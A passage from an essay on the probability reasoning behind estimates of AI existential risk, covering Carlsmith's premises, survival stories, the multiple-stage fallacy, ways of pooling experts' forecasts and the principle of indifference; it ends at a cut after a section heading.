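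Dung replies that a catch-all completes the list but doesn't help anyone estimate the risk, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He is right that adding a catch-all doesn't tell us its probability, but leaving it out amounts to setting that probability to zero. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth story, "something else saves us", and gives it 20%, the risk falls from 6.25% to 5%. At 90%, the risk falls to about 0.6%.

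Some people put a lot of weight on possibilities they cannot name. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, who is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, places most of his hope in some surprise he hasn't thought of. In the same exchange, Carlsmith suspects that the biggest source of danger may be ways of seizing power that nobody can think of yet.

Whether the products really are bounds depends on several conditions. For a person with coherent credences, the relation between Carlsmith's product and the total risk is

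P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises are true) + P(catastrophe in some other way)

The last term cannot be negative, so the product is a lower bound. For survival stories the relation is

P(catastrophe) = P(every listed story fails) − P(every listed story fails, but humanity survives anyway)

Here the product is an upper bound, but the second equation only holds if each listed story guarantees survival. Carlsmith also restated his premises positively, as a list resembling survival stories: humanity avoids his scenario if APS systems prove impossible, or if nobody has strong incentives to build them, and so on. Multiplying the chances that they all fail gives the same 5%, which is still a lower bound on the total risk because a world without APS systems could suffer a different AI catastrophe.

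Some estimates are neither kind of bound. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses one by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives five ways to avoid catastrophe:

- 10% that nobody builds artificial superintelligence
- 70% that ordinary training makes it safe
- 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training fails
- 60% that people catch dangerous systems in time and shut them down
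- 20% that AI is unable to defeat humanity even then

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. This could overstate the total risk from AI because it omits other ways to survive, or understate it because an AI that safely obeys its owner might still help that owner commit mass murder. The blogger counts misuse separately, at 8%.

The two bounds must also refer to the same event, or to two events where one includes the other. The difference in dates between Carlsmith and Cappelen and colleagues doesn't matter, since a lower bound on the risk by 2070 is also a lower bound on the risk over thousands of years. But the difference in definitions does matter, because Cappelen and colleagues don't count a future in which AI rules but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom, while Carlsmith's "permanent disempowerment" might well include it.

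Finally, the bounds can be wrong if the credences that go into them are wrong. If the fifth premise deserves 5% instead of 40%, Carlsmith's product is 0.6%, and his 5% is not a lower bound on the risk a well-informed person would assign. Combining the methods, which Dung hopes will give a range "without any blindspots", can protect against forgotten stories but not against bad estimates of the stories on the list.

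### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone, rejects this kind of multiplication altogether. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

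Silver's low initial estimate may still have been reasonable. If he had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and given 75% to passing the last two together, his total would have been 4.7%. More likely, he erred by estimating the late stages without considering what Trump's success in the early ones would show about his strength as a candidate.

Yudkowsky's charge has three parts: people fail to take the earlier steps into account, they avoid probabilities close to 1, and they forget that an outcome may not need every step on the list. The damage from ignoring earlier steps can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If AI is easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the steps tend to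 happen together, and the true probability of all six is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%

The same mistake affects survival stories. Suppose a hard world and an easy world are equally likely, and each of four safeguards fails 90% of the time in the hard world and 10% of the time in the easy one. The chance that all four fail is about 33%, but multiplying four separate estimates of 50% gives 6.25%. A supposed upper bound can therefore be much too low if the forecaster treats the safeguards as independent. Cappelen and colleagues ask for conditional estimates and note that an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to oversee as well as harder to align. But a forecaster who has only imagined alignment failing may not lower their confidence in oversight enough.

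Avoiding extreme probabilities at each step can also make the final estimate much too low. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who assigns 80% to each gets 26%. Soares gave the three premises of Carlsmith's argument credences of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because he might not have allowed enough for this fallacy.

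However, caution can push the total up. A forecaster who writes 20% for a step whose probability should be 2% makes the product ten times too high. Knowing which way the error goes requires knowing the right probabilities for the steps, which is usually what people disagree about. Harms shows how finer division can inflate a risk. If someone divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, they get a 63% chance of destruction, even though the 99% may have been little more than a guess.

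*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar error in adding the probabilities of many routes to an outcome. If a forecaster assigns 3% to each of twenty mutually exclusive routes that should each get 1%, the total is 60% instead of 20%.

Bentham's Bulldog defends his estimate by saying that he did take the earlier stages into account, and that people who don't split up a story often forget how many things it requires. Harms doubts that saying "given the earlier stages" is enough to make anyone imagine those stages properly. Carlsmith recognised all three dangers in his own report, and added that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go right or wrong. Acknowledging these dangers seems better than following Yudkowsky's advice to give up multiplication, because a forecaster who states a total directly may make the same mistakes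 without showing any steps for others to check.

### Valid arithmetic and disputed inputs

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate Carlsmith's premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their medians, in order, as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%, against his original 5%, but the estimates for the separate premises show a much larger disagreement. The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, given the first three, they multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. The superforecasters thus thought dangerous systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but were far more confident that people would contain them.

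They also disagreed about whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely an ethical question. Discussing the fourth and fifth premises would do more to settle the dispute than comparing 1% with 5%.

Multiplying all six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the superforecasters' overall estimate. The gap might be a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also come from taking medians across different people's answers. Suppose three forecasters assign two steps probabilities of 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 20% and 20%. Their products are 8%, 8% and 4%, with a median of 8%. The median for each step is 20%, so multiplying the medians gives only 4%, even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

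Like the other rules of coherence, the chain rule only describes how a person's credences must fit together. It is always valid, but it gives no reason to believe the probabilities being multiplied. With six equally likely steps, a forecaster gets a total of 0.01% if each step is about 21.5%, 5% if each is about 61%, and 90% if each is about 98%. Someone who already has a total in mind can therefore choose steps that produce it, perhaps without noticing. The probabilities need support from elsewhere, such as experiments, historical cases or arguments about how AI systems behave. Replacing an uncertain input with its average can introduce a further error.

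*We made a map of the Doom Debate* (Herrington and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tree for estimating the risk of existential catastrophe within a chosen period, intended to make the inputs easier to compare. The tree first separates worlds where AI worsens the danger from worlds where it doesn't. It then divides the AI worlds by whether most of the danger comes from a single system or from several, and the single-system worlds by whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe and expects to cause it. Each division covers every case, so the tree adds up the risks in all the branches and needs no separate catch-all.

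Users fill in their own probabilities, and the site calculates which disagreements matter most. In one example, a user gives worlds with several dangerous systems a probability of about 44%, so raising the risk in those worlds from 10% to 15% raises the user's total by 2.2 percentage points (44% of 5).

Building the tree led its makers to take more seriously the possibility that a powerful, otherwise aligned AI might cause a catastrophe by mistake. But some readers saw little point in asking whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted the tree to include questions they thought more important, such as how fast AI will improve and whether governments will agree on a ban. Even a tree that covers every possibility can divide them in ways that make their probabilities hard to judge.

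## Averaging over uncertain inputs and disagreeing experts

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of several steps are often unsure what each probability should be. Someone might suspect that advanced AI will be either fairly easy to contain or very hard, with a 10% probability that people fail to contain it in the first case and 90% in the second. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), an essay by a health economist, argues that this kind of uncertainty makes a catastrophe much less likely than most people in the field think. The argument doesn't work for a coherent person's credence, but it does show that the choice of average can greatly change the estimate.

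### The simulation behind the 1.6%

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates of AI risk. The essay adapts Carlsmith's six steps. It assumes that someone invents artificial general intelligence, sets no deadline, and counts only catastrophes in which AI escapes human control. Forty-two readers of online forums with an interest in AI risk gave a probability for each step. Their average answers ranged from 57%, for AI going on to disempower nearly all of humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build it. The product of the six averages is 18.7%. When Froolow asked directly for the overall probability of catastrophe, the average answer was 23.2%.

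Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why humanity sees no aliens. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single very low answer makes the product small, because none of the others can be higher than 100%. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

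That 1.6% is a geometric mean. To find the geometric mean of n numbers, one multiplies them and takes the nth root. Froolow applied this to the odds from each run and converted the result back to a probability. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.65%, six times as high. In reply to critics, Froolow also multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, without mixing people:

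| What Froolow averaged | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated products, mixing different people's answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own product | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Most of the fall to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of mean. The simulation hardly affects the arithmetic mean, because multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives 9.74% without it. The original 18.7% was higher because Froolow had also used the geometric mean of odds for each step. This mean gives extreme answers a lot of influence. It raised the steps where many people had answered close to 100%, then lowered the final average because many of the products were close to zero. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

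### Two uncertain steps

A smaller example shows what is going on. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely cases, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The two means are

arithmetic: (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 4 = 25%

geometric: (0.01 × 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.81)^(1/4) = 9%

The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is about 12.5%. In three of the four cases the risk is below 10%, so the world is probably low-risk. But if 1,000 imagined worlds are divided equally among the four cases, catastrophe happens in 250 of them, and in most of those the risk was 81%.

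Now suppose the two probabilities rise and fall together because, as in the earlier example with six steps, both depend on how hard AI is to control. The risk is then either 1% or 81%, and the arithmetic mean is 41%. In general, the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities move together. Here that is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The geometric mean of the risk probabilities is 9% whether or not the two inputs move together.

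Critics of the essay objected that drawing each answer from a different person treats the steps as unrelated. Froolow replied that the correlations between respondents' answers were mostly weak, and that an error of about half wouldn't overturn a conclusion about orders of magnitude. However, those correlations only show whether people who are pessimistic about one step are also pessimistic about another, while a forecaster needs to know whether the steps themselves have a common cause. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) similarly argues that structural relationships between the layers of safety in Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories make destruction more likely than it first appears.

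### Why a spread does not lower a credence

The weighted-sum rule requires a coherent person who is unsure of the risk to set their credence to the arithmetic mean of the possible values, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 81% must have a credence of 41%.

If the forecaster instead adopts the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a risk of about 17%, a bookmaker can exploit them. Suppose that people would survive the catastrophe to settle bets, and that researchers will soon find out which risk is the true one. Before the researchers report, the forecaster sells the bookmaker a ticket for $17 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. The bookmaker also bets the forecaster $40 at even odds that the risk will prove low. If the risk proves high, the forecaster will think it fair to buy the ticket back for $81, losing $64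 on the ticket but winning $40 on the bet. If it proves low, the fair price will be $1, so the forecaster gains $16 on the ticket but loses $40 on the bet. The forecaster loses $24 in either case.

The spread is still useful for deciding what to do. Froolow gives the example of a house with a 10% overall chance of catching fire each year. The chance is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise, so the owner should find out who did it before paying for expensive insurance. In the simulation, one of the steps that best separated dangerous worlds from safe ones was whether AI that had started to do damage would go on to disempower humanity, so Froolow recommended more research on containment.

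The spread also matters when a risk repeats. A known 10% chance of fire each year leaves a 35% chance of ten years without a fire. But if the 10% is an average of 50% with a bad electrician and 1% otherwise, the probability that the electrician was bad is about 18%, and the chance of ten years without a fire is about 74%. A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk from AI should therefore work out the risk by 2100 under each hypothesis and average the results, instead of averaging the yearly risks first. In all these cases, the forecaster has one precise credence in each outcome, unlike someone who uses a range to represent belief.

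### Three ways to pool a panel

Anyone summarizing several people's conflicting estimates must also choose how to average them, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In the AI Impacts survey of researchers, the mean estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was more than three times the median. The next table compares three averaging rules on an invented panel of five people, who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

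| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The lowest answer changes from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 23.2% | 5% | 1.6% |
| The middle answer changes from 5% to 10% | 24.2% | 10% | 7.1% |
| The highest answer changes from 90% to 99.9% | 25.2% | 5% | 14.4% |

The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the member who said 90%, and barely changes if the most optimistic member says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, which is why Froolow changed every 0% to 1%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, even if there are good reasons for them.

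Philosophers and statisticians compare such rules by their properties. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, discuss two that sound hard to reject. Unanimity preservation requires that if all members have the same credences, the panel has them too. External Bayesianity requires that when everyone learns the same evidence and agrees on its strength, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after.

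All three rules preserve unanimity, but the arithmetic mean fails the other test because its result depends on whether the panel updates before or after pooling. Suppose the panel learns of an incident that all five members consider three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. If they update separately and then pool, the arithmetic mean is 31%. If they pool first and then update the mean of 23.2%, the result is 48%. The geometric mean of odds gives 16.4% in either order, because tripling everyone's odds triples their geometric mean. The median gives 13.6% in either order, but this holds in general only for yes-or-no questions and panels with an odd number of members.

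Questions with more than two possible answers are a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of A, B and C will happen. One expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, another gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is a third for each outcome. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, which adds up to about 97%, and the medians add up to 75%. Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% brings each outcome back to a third, but the combined probability for A then depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C.

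This conflict has no general solution. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites a theorem that, with more than two outcomes, only arithmetic averaging (with or without weights) both preserves unanimity and makes the panel's probability for an event depend solely on the members' probabilities for that event. Since arithmetic averaging isn't externally Bayesian, the only rules with all three properties are those that adopt one member's opinion. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), arithmetic averaging of incoherent members' credences usually gives an incoherent result, while geometric pooling, which includes the rescaling, always gives a coherent one.

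### Why coherence does not choose the rule

Each of these properties is reasonable only under some assumptions about the panel. For external Bayesianity, suppose one member is right and nobody knows which. The arithmetic mean is then the correct starting point, but the incident should also change how much each member counts. If the incident had a 60% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise, the member who gave catastrophe 90% gave the incident a 56% chance, and the member who gave catastrophe 0.1% gave the incident about 20%. Reweighting all five members in proportion to the probability they gave the incident raises the first member's share from 20% to 38%, and the weighted average of the updated answers is 48%, the same as when the panel pools first. The arithmetic mean seemed to fail only because the weights stayed fixed. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*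 (2024) likewise argues that people with different priors shouldn't have to satisfy the strict condition, and proposes a weaker one that arithmetic pooling can meet.

Even when experts agree on a probability, their combined evidence can support a different one. Suppose two experts begin with a credence of 50%, gather independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 against the proposition, so the combined ratio is 9 to 1, and someone who knows all this should have a credence of 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the answer would be 50%. Averaging the experts' credences would give 25% in both cases. For panels like these, whose members hold private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities, with a correction for the shared prior. They consider geometric averaging suitable for people who interpret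 the same information differently, and they defend the arithmetic mean only as a fair way of representing the members' opinions.

The 2022 tournament falls in between, because participants shared their reasons for months but still brought different expertise. It is unclear how much of their remaining disagreement came from private evidence and how much from different priors.

On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean, when recent forecasts were given more weight. This weighting made a bigger difference than the choice of averaging rule, since the arithmetic mean's error was 0.138 without it. These results are a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds for ordinary forecasting questions. They are weaker evidence about AI catastrophe,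 because no forecasts of it have been scored and the most extreme answers may come from people who misunderstood the question.

The probability axioms don't settle how to pool a panel's answers, because they apply to one person's credences. Even if every member is coherent, many different pooled answers will be coherent too. A strictly Bayesian observer would treat the members' answers as evidence and conditionalize on them instead of using a fixed averaging rule. As Dietrich and List point out, this requires the observer to have a probability for every possible set of answers under every hypothesis, and it is unclear where a group could get such probabilities or how it could agree on them. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for geometric pooling*, show that the observer's result matches geometric pooling under conditions they describe as restrictive.

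Two coherent observers can draw different conclusions from the same panel of experts. Suppose both begin with a credence of 5% in an AI catastrophe and then learn that most AI safety researchers are very worried. One thinks such worry is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and moves to about 17%. The other thinks that worried people choose this career whether or not the danger is real, and stays at 5%.

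## Ignorance and the claim that doom is fifty-fifty

If the opinions of experts don't settle what to believe, a forecaster might try to start from ignorance instead. Nobody knows how advanced AI will turn out, the argument goes, and it will either destroy humanity or not, so the probability of doom is one half. This relies on the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named but did not like. If a partition has n cases, and a person has no reason to favour any of them over another, the principle gives each a probability of 1/n. The argument has three premises:

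1. People have no reason to think doom more likely than its opposite, or less likely.
2. Doom and its opposite are the right cases to compare.
3. Cases between which people have no reason to discriminate should get equal probability.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%, and needs a specific argument for any other number. He has thought about AI a lot, though, and puts the risk of extinction at 33% rather than 50%.

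### What the argument assumes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes having no evidence from having evenly balanced evidence. Having no evidence is rare outside made-up examples, and it is certainly not our situation with AI. We know that companies are trying hard to build more capable systems, that methods for controlling these systems are imperfect, and that almost everyone wants to survive. For the first premise to be true, this evidence would have to balance exactly. But the most obvious meaning of "balanced" is that the outcomes are equally probable given the evidence, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

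The third premise is the principle itself. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer (2009) considers it close to true by definition. Anyone with more reason to believe A than B has a reason to prefer A, so someone with no reason to prefer either must have equal reason to believe both. This argument assumes that reasons for belief come in measurable amounts. Critics reply that a completely ignorant person should have a range of probabilities, or no probability at all.

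The second premise causes the most problems, because people who know nothing about a statement usually know nothing about more detailed versions of it either. Suppose someone gives 50% to "bloxors are greeblic and frimmish" and 50% to "bloxors are greeblic but not frimmish". The two statements exclude each other, so to be coherent this person must be certain that bloxors are greeblic, without knowing what any of the words mean. Nobody can coherently give 50% each to AI, a pandemic and nuclear war being the first thing to wipe out humanity, because the probabilities would add up to 150%.

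### How the answer depends on the cases

A standard example, in the style of paradoxes that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, is a factory that makes cubes with edges up to one foot long. Suppose we know nothing else about the cubes and want the probability that one has an edge of at most half a foot. Spreading probability evenly over the possible lengths gives 1/2. But these are also the cubes with faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, and with volumes of at most an eighth of a cubic foot. Spreading probability evenly over areas gives 1/4, and over volumes 1/8. A coherent person can accept only one of these answers, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

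The same problem arises for a forecaster who has no idea how large the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is. By the weighted-sum rule, their credence in the catastrophe should be the average of the possible risks, but this depends on what they spread evenly:

| What the forecaster spreads credence over | Credence in catastrophe by 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| The total risk, from 0% to 100% | 50% |
| The yearly risk, from 0% to 100%, if it is the same every year | 98.7% |
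| The order of magnitude of the total risk, from one in a million to certainty | 7.2% |

In the second row, the chance of getting through all 74 years is (1 − h)^74, where h is the yearly risk. This averages 1/75 over all values of h, so the chance of catastrophe is 74/75.

If every outcome on a list gets equal probability, the probability of doom depends on how the outcomes are divided. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths, including people using AI as a weapon and AI escaping human control. If the list contains these two paths and "no catastrophe", doom gets two thirds. If the outcomes are that AI never surpasses humans, that it surpasses them safely, and that it surpasses them and causes a catastrophe, doom gets one third.

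Physicists faced a similar choice when they worked out how likely two particles are to share a state. With two states, there are four arrangements if it matters which particle is which, and the particles share a state in half of them. If only the number of particles in each state matters, there are three arrangements, and the chance of sharing is two thirds. If particles can't share a state, the chance is zero. Physicists needed experiments to learn that photons follow the rule that gives two thirds, electrons follow the rule that gives zero, and no known particles follow the rule that gives one half.

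Some divisions are obviously artificial. In Huemer's example, someone has an unknown playing card in their pocket, and the chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. One could instead divide the cards into threes, fours and all others, then divide the fours into clubs and non-clubs, and get 1/6. Hardly anyone would take the 1/6 seriously, because a pack consists of 52 separate cards, but the possible futures of AI have no such obvious units.

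### Indifference about survival stories

Grossi applies the principle to the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Someone indifferent about the stories gives each one a 50% chance, like the moderate optimist in their paper, and gets a risk of 6.25%. The same person would get a risk of 50% by being indifferent about destruction itself.

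Grossi then points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and assigns half of oversight's 50% to each. If alignment has failed, only the 25% for the other methods remains, so oversight fails with a probability of 75%. The risk becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

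This is 50% higher than 6.25%, though Grossi calls it a rise of roughly 33%.

A ban on research into powerful AI is also a crude way of controlling it. Grossi therefore divides oversight again, into methods that need aligned AI, methods that amount to a ban, and everything else, and gives each a third of oversight's 50% chance of success. If the ban and alignment have both failed, only "everything else" can work, so oversight fails with a probability of about 83.3% and the risk is 10.4%.

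Finally, Grossi returns to the original four stories and adds a catch-all for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving the catch-all a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.125%. If it contains four stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 6.25% × 0.5^4, or 0.39%.

The highest of these estimates is almost 27 times the lowest, although none of the changes came from testing or observing AI. Some changes are better justified than others. If certain kinds of oversight need aligned AI, they can't help once alignment has failed, and a coherent person has to allow for this. But they don't have to divide the 50% equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If methods that need aligned AI accounted for a fifth of it, the risk would be 7.5%, and if they accounted for nine tenths, it would be 11.9%. Cappelen and colleagues' figure for oversight also already assumes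 that alignment has failed, so someone who reached 50% by considering only methods that work without aligned AI has nothing to subtract.

The 25% estimate also conflicts with Grossi's assumptions. He assumes that aligned AI guarantees successful oversight, and that successful oversight is equally likely to come through aligned AI or through other methods. If alignment has a 50% chance, then successful oversight through aligned AI also has a 50% chance, and so does successful oversight through other methods. Since the two are mutually exclusive, the other methods would have to succeed every time alignment fails, which makes the risk zero. To get 25%, Grossi could assume that aligned AI leads to successful oversight only half the time, and that the other methods have a 25% chance whether or not alignment fails.

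The division into three is harder to justify because a ban is already in the model as the cultural plateau. Counting it again as a kind of oversight lowers the chance that the remaining methods work from 25% to about 17%, even though nobody has learned anything about them.

The fall to 0.39% also depends on how a person chooses to assign the probabilities. Someone who gives the whole catch-all 50% can keep that figure after learning that it contains four stories, by giving each about a 16% chance of coming true if the others fail. The number of stories alone is no reason to raise the total, though their content might be. If there is also a danger nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance of destroying humanity even when a survival story comes true, the risk goes from 0.39% back up to about 50%.

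Grossi concludes that no number or range for the catch-all is sensible, and that any number for the overall risk therefore depends on an assumption about the catch-all. This seems right for someone who has only the principle of indifference to rely on. Someone with evidence could do better, for example by knowing how often something unforeseen averted a disaster that experts had predicted.

### Attempts to repair the principle

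Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* counts the physicist Edwin Jaynes among the main contenders for resolving the paradox. Jaynes appealed to symmetry, requiring people to assign the same probabilities in two problems whenever they have the same knowledge about both. If someone knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, swapping the names "heads" and "tails" leaves the problem unchanged, so each must get one half. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a similarly strict version of the principle of indifference, for outcomes that differ only in their labels. Doom and its opposite differ in much more than their labels. Doom means that billions of people die or lose power despite trying not to, while its opposite includes nearly every other way the future could go. Symmetry therefore gives no reason to choose one half, or any other number.

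Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a person spreads their probability:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A person should choose the highest-entropy probabilities that fit what they know. With natural logarithms, the entropy of a 50–50 split is 0.69, and that of a 10–90 split is 0.33. Someone who knows nothing and considers two cases should therefore choose 50–50, but with three cases they should give each a third, so the result still depends on how they divide up the possibilities.

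Maximum entropy does at least use partial knowledge, but its answer depends on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose a person gives AI a 40% chance of surpassing humans by 2100 and thinks that only such AI could cause a catastrophe. If they split the 40% equally between "safe" and "catastrophic", the risk is 20%. If they instead count AI that is safe because it is aligned and AI that is safe because people contain it as separate outcomes, the risk is 13.3%. The method also fails if a forecaster sets no deadline and treats all future years alike. Any equal positive probability for infinitely many years adds up to more than 1, and a probability of zero for each adds up to zero.

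Huemer suggests applying indifference only to the most basic facts in the order of explanation. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it is not. Indifference between on and off gives a 50% chance that the lamp is on, while indifference among the three colours gives a one-third chance. Huemer prefers one third because the marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on.

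By this standard, the fifty-fifty argument makes the same mistake as being indifferent about the lamp. If AI destroys humanity, earlier facts will explain why, such as how hard AI is to align and what governments did about it. Huemer's rule is a good reason to reject a probability of one half, but it doesn't give forecasters another number, because nobody has a list of the basic facts. He suggests using the most basic level one knows of. People who discover a new explanation should then revise their credences to what they would have been had they known of it from the start. For Grossi's hidden stories, the estimate would depend heavily on which stories people happen to have discovered.

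Even at the basic level, people must choose how to divide the possibilities. Huemer considers a process that produces either A or B each time, and spreads credence evenly over its possible chances of producing A. After 98 As in a row, the probability of another A is then 99%. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, objects that the chance might change. One could divide the possibilities into a fixed chance, a chance that has been fixed so far but now drops to zero, and anything else. The 98 As fit the first two equally well, so if those two started out equally probable, the probability of another A is only about 50%.

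Similarly, a long record of safe AI systems fits both the hypothesis that AI will stay safe and the hypothesis that it will stay safe only until it is powerful enough to defeat people. Someone who starts out thinking these equally probable will still think so after seeing any number of safe systems too weak to defeat anyone.

Another proposal is to give simpler hypotheses more probability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows why some such preference is necessary. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each either black or white, and the first 100 turn out to be black. If every pattern of colours among the rest is equally probable, the chance that all the ravens are black is 1 in 2^900. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the general point that someone who starts with equal probabilities for every sequence of observations can never learn from experience.

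Preferring simple patterns solves this problem, but "people keep control of AI" and "people lose control of AI" are about equally simple, and each covers an enormous number of detailed futures. Simplicity may help a forecaster compare precise hypotheses about how AI systems behave, but the forecaster would still have to work out how probable a catastrophe is under each one, and would no longer be reasoning from ignorance alone.

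### From ignorance to safety

Some people treat ignorance as a reason for a probability of catastrophe close to zero. Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would bring and nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means that every specific scenario is unlikely, and he calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility like any other imagined future. He also thinks people who argue about the future from a blank slate drift towards pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything fits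 together.

Cowen's case for going ahead with AI rests partly on ignorance and partly on a comparison with the alternatives. He argues that the long period of slow technological change and American dominance is ending anyway, so holding AI back would not keep the world as it is. He also argues that AI could bring great benefits, help against other existential risks and preserve America's lead over China. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. Alexander's reply leaves out the comparison, which someone could accept even if they thought catastrophe fairly likely.

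The claim about distant possibilities is weaker. Each specific scenario may well be unlikely, but doom covers many scenarios. If a person gives 1% to each of 100 scenarios and 30 of them end in catastrophe, the total risk is 30%. Alexander imagines a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and with enough such scenarios, "they kill everyone" is only one of a hundred. This shouldn't reassure anyone, because the scenarios are neither equally detailed nor equally likely. Counting them to get 1% is the same mistake as counting doom and its opposite to get 50%.

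Cowen might instead mean that disasters on this scale are rare, so the estimate should stay low without strong evidence to the contrary. Alexander replies that the answer depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity. But an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and by his account the new species wiped out the old one every time. Huemer's calculation for the process with two outcomes gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that an unbroken run of n results will continue. This makes the risk from the next major invention about 1%, and the risk from a more intelligent successor about 93%. To use either figure for AI, a forecaster has to argue that AI is more like the cases behind that figure than the cases behind the other.

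### Who has to prove what

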